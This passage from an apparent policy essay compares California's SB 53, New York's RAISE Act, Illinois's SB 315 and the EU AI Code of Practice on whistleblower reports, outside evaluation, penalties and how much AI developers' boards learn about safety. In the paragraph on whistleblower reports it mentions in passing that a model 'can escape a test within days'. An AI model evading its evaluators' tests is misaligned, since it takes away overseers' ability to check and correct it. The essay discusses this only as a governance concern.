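| Reports to directors | Whistleblowers' reports, at least once a quarter | No equivalent rule | Assurance that risk controls are adequate |
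| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who deal with catastrophic risks and requires an anonymous channel | No new protection | No retaliation against staff who inform the authorities |
| Outside checks | Developers disclose how far outside evaluators were involved | No compulsory audit | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

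SB 53 applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. Their frameworks must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its own safety procedures, but the law does not specify what those practices should be. A company could probably comply with one paragraph about a committee of executives that does not mention its directors.

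The rule on whistleblowers' reports is the closest California comes to regulating what a board knows. A large developer must let the relevant staff report dangers anonymously, give those who do monthly updates on its response, and share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company does not have to show it to that person. This gives directors a source of information that the chief executive is not supposed to filter. But it works only if someone files a report, and quarterly sharing may be too slow when a model can escape a test within days.

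At OpenAI, the rule would cover the directors of the company that builds the models. Kolter is not one of them, but under the agreement with California he receives whatever the company regularly sends its directors, so he should see the reports too. Anthropic's trustees are not directors either, and would have to use their separate right to request information to get the reports.

Legal protection for staff also depends on whom they tell. Companies are giving outside evaluators access faster than legislators are protecting the staff who talk to them. SB 53 protects qualifying employees who report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to deal with it, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR. The EU Code's promise against retaliation likewise covers information given to the authorities. If Korbak's account is correct,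 these rules would have offered little help, because the conversations were with METR.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The law would probably cover a false announcement that a company's safety committee had to approve every release. It probably would not cover a vague claim to have independent directors, because that concerns the board in general rather than catastrophic risks. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes, based on the $17 billion in revenue it reported for the third quarter of 2026.

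Another part of the law penalises large developers that break their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less in them. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, accuses Anthropic of doing this. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the charge in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which is that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that the weaker one contains nothing binding about models it uses only internally. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when that was politically risky and had argued for a stronger version. Both men may be right, since a company can want strict rules for everyone and still avoid binding itself more tightly than its competitors.

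New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days. It also creates an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee developers. None of its provisions gives directors new information.

The EU Code covers boards in the most detail. One way to comply is to make a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, responsible for overseeing severe risks. Developers must also give the people responsible for these risks enough staff, money and information to do the job. These terms resemble the tests of information and capacity, and OpenAI's safety committee might struggle to show that it meets them if it really has no staff of its own. Signatories also agree not to store or analyse the data from outside evaluators' tests without permission, according to wording quoted by the Future of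 Life Institute (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Code is less useful to the public because most of the evidence goes to the EU's AI Office. Before releasing a model, a developer must explain to the office why it considers the risks acceptable, but it needs to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to manage the risks.

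Illinois's SB 315 appears to go further than California or New York by requiring outside audits of large developers. Outsiders would learn more about boards from these audits if the auditors could read committee papers and had to report directly to the directors. An audit limited to whether the company had followed its published framework would not show whether the board approved everything managers proposed.

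Enforcement has so far revealed little about any board. California's complaint against OpenAI opens by citing older laws. SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish yearly figures on whistleblowers' reports, starting in 2027, but the figures will be anonymous and combined across companies, so readers won't be able to compare OpenAI with Google.

California's law, New York's law and the EU Code don't require companies to publish the records that would show whether directors had changed a decision. These include the board's minutes, how each director voted on a release, and the name of the person who approved it. Companies also don't have to disclose how many objections their managers overruled, or how long directors had to read a safety report before deciding. Securities filings add details about who elects directors and what they own, but they don't routinely include these records either.

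Directors might speak less openly if competitors and journalists could read full minutes, which would also contain details useful to attackers. These are good reasons to keep the minutes private, but they don't apply to a yearly count of the releases a committee reviewed, delayed and changed, or of the objections that managers overruled.
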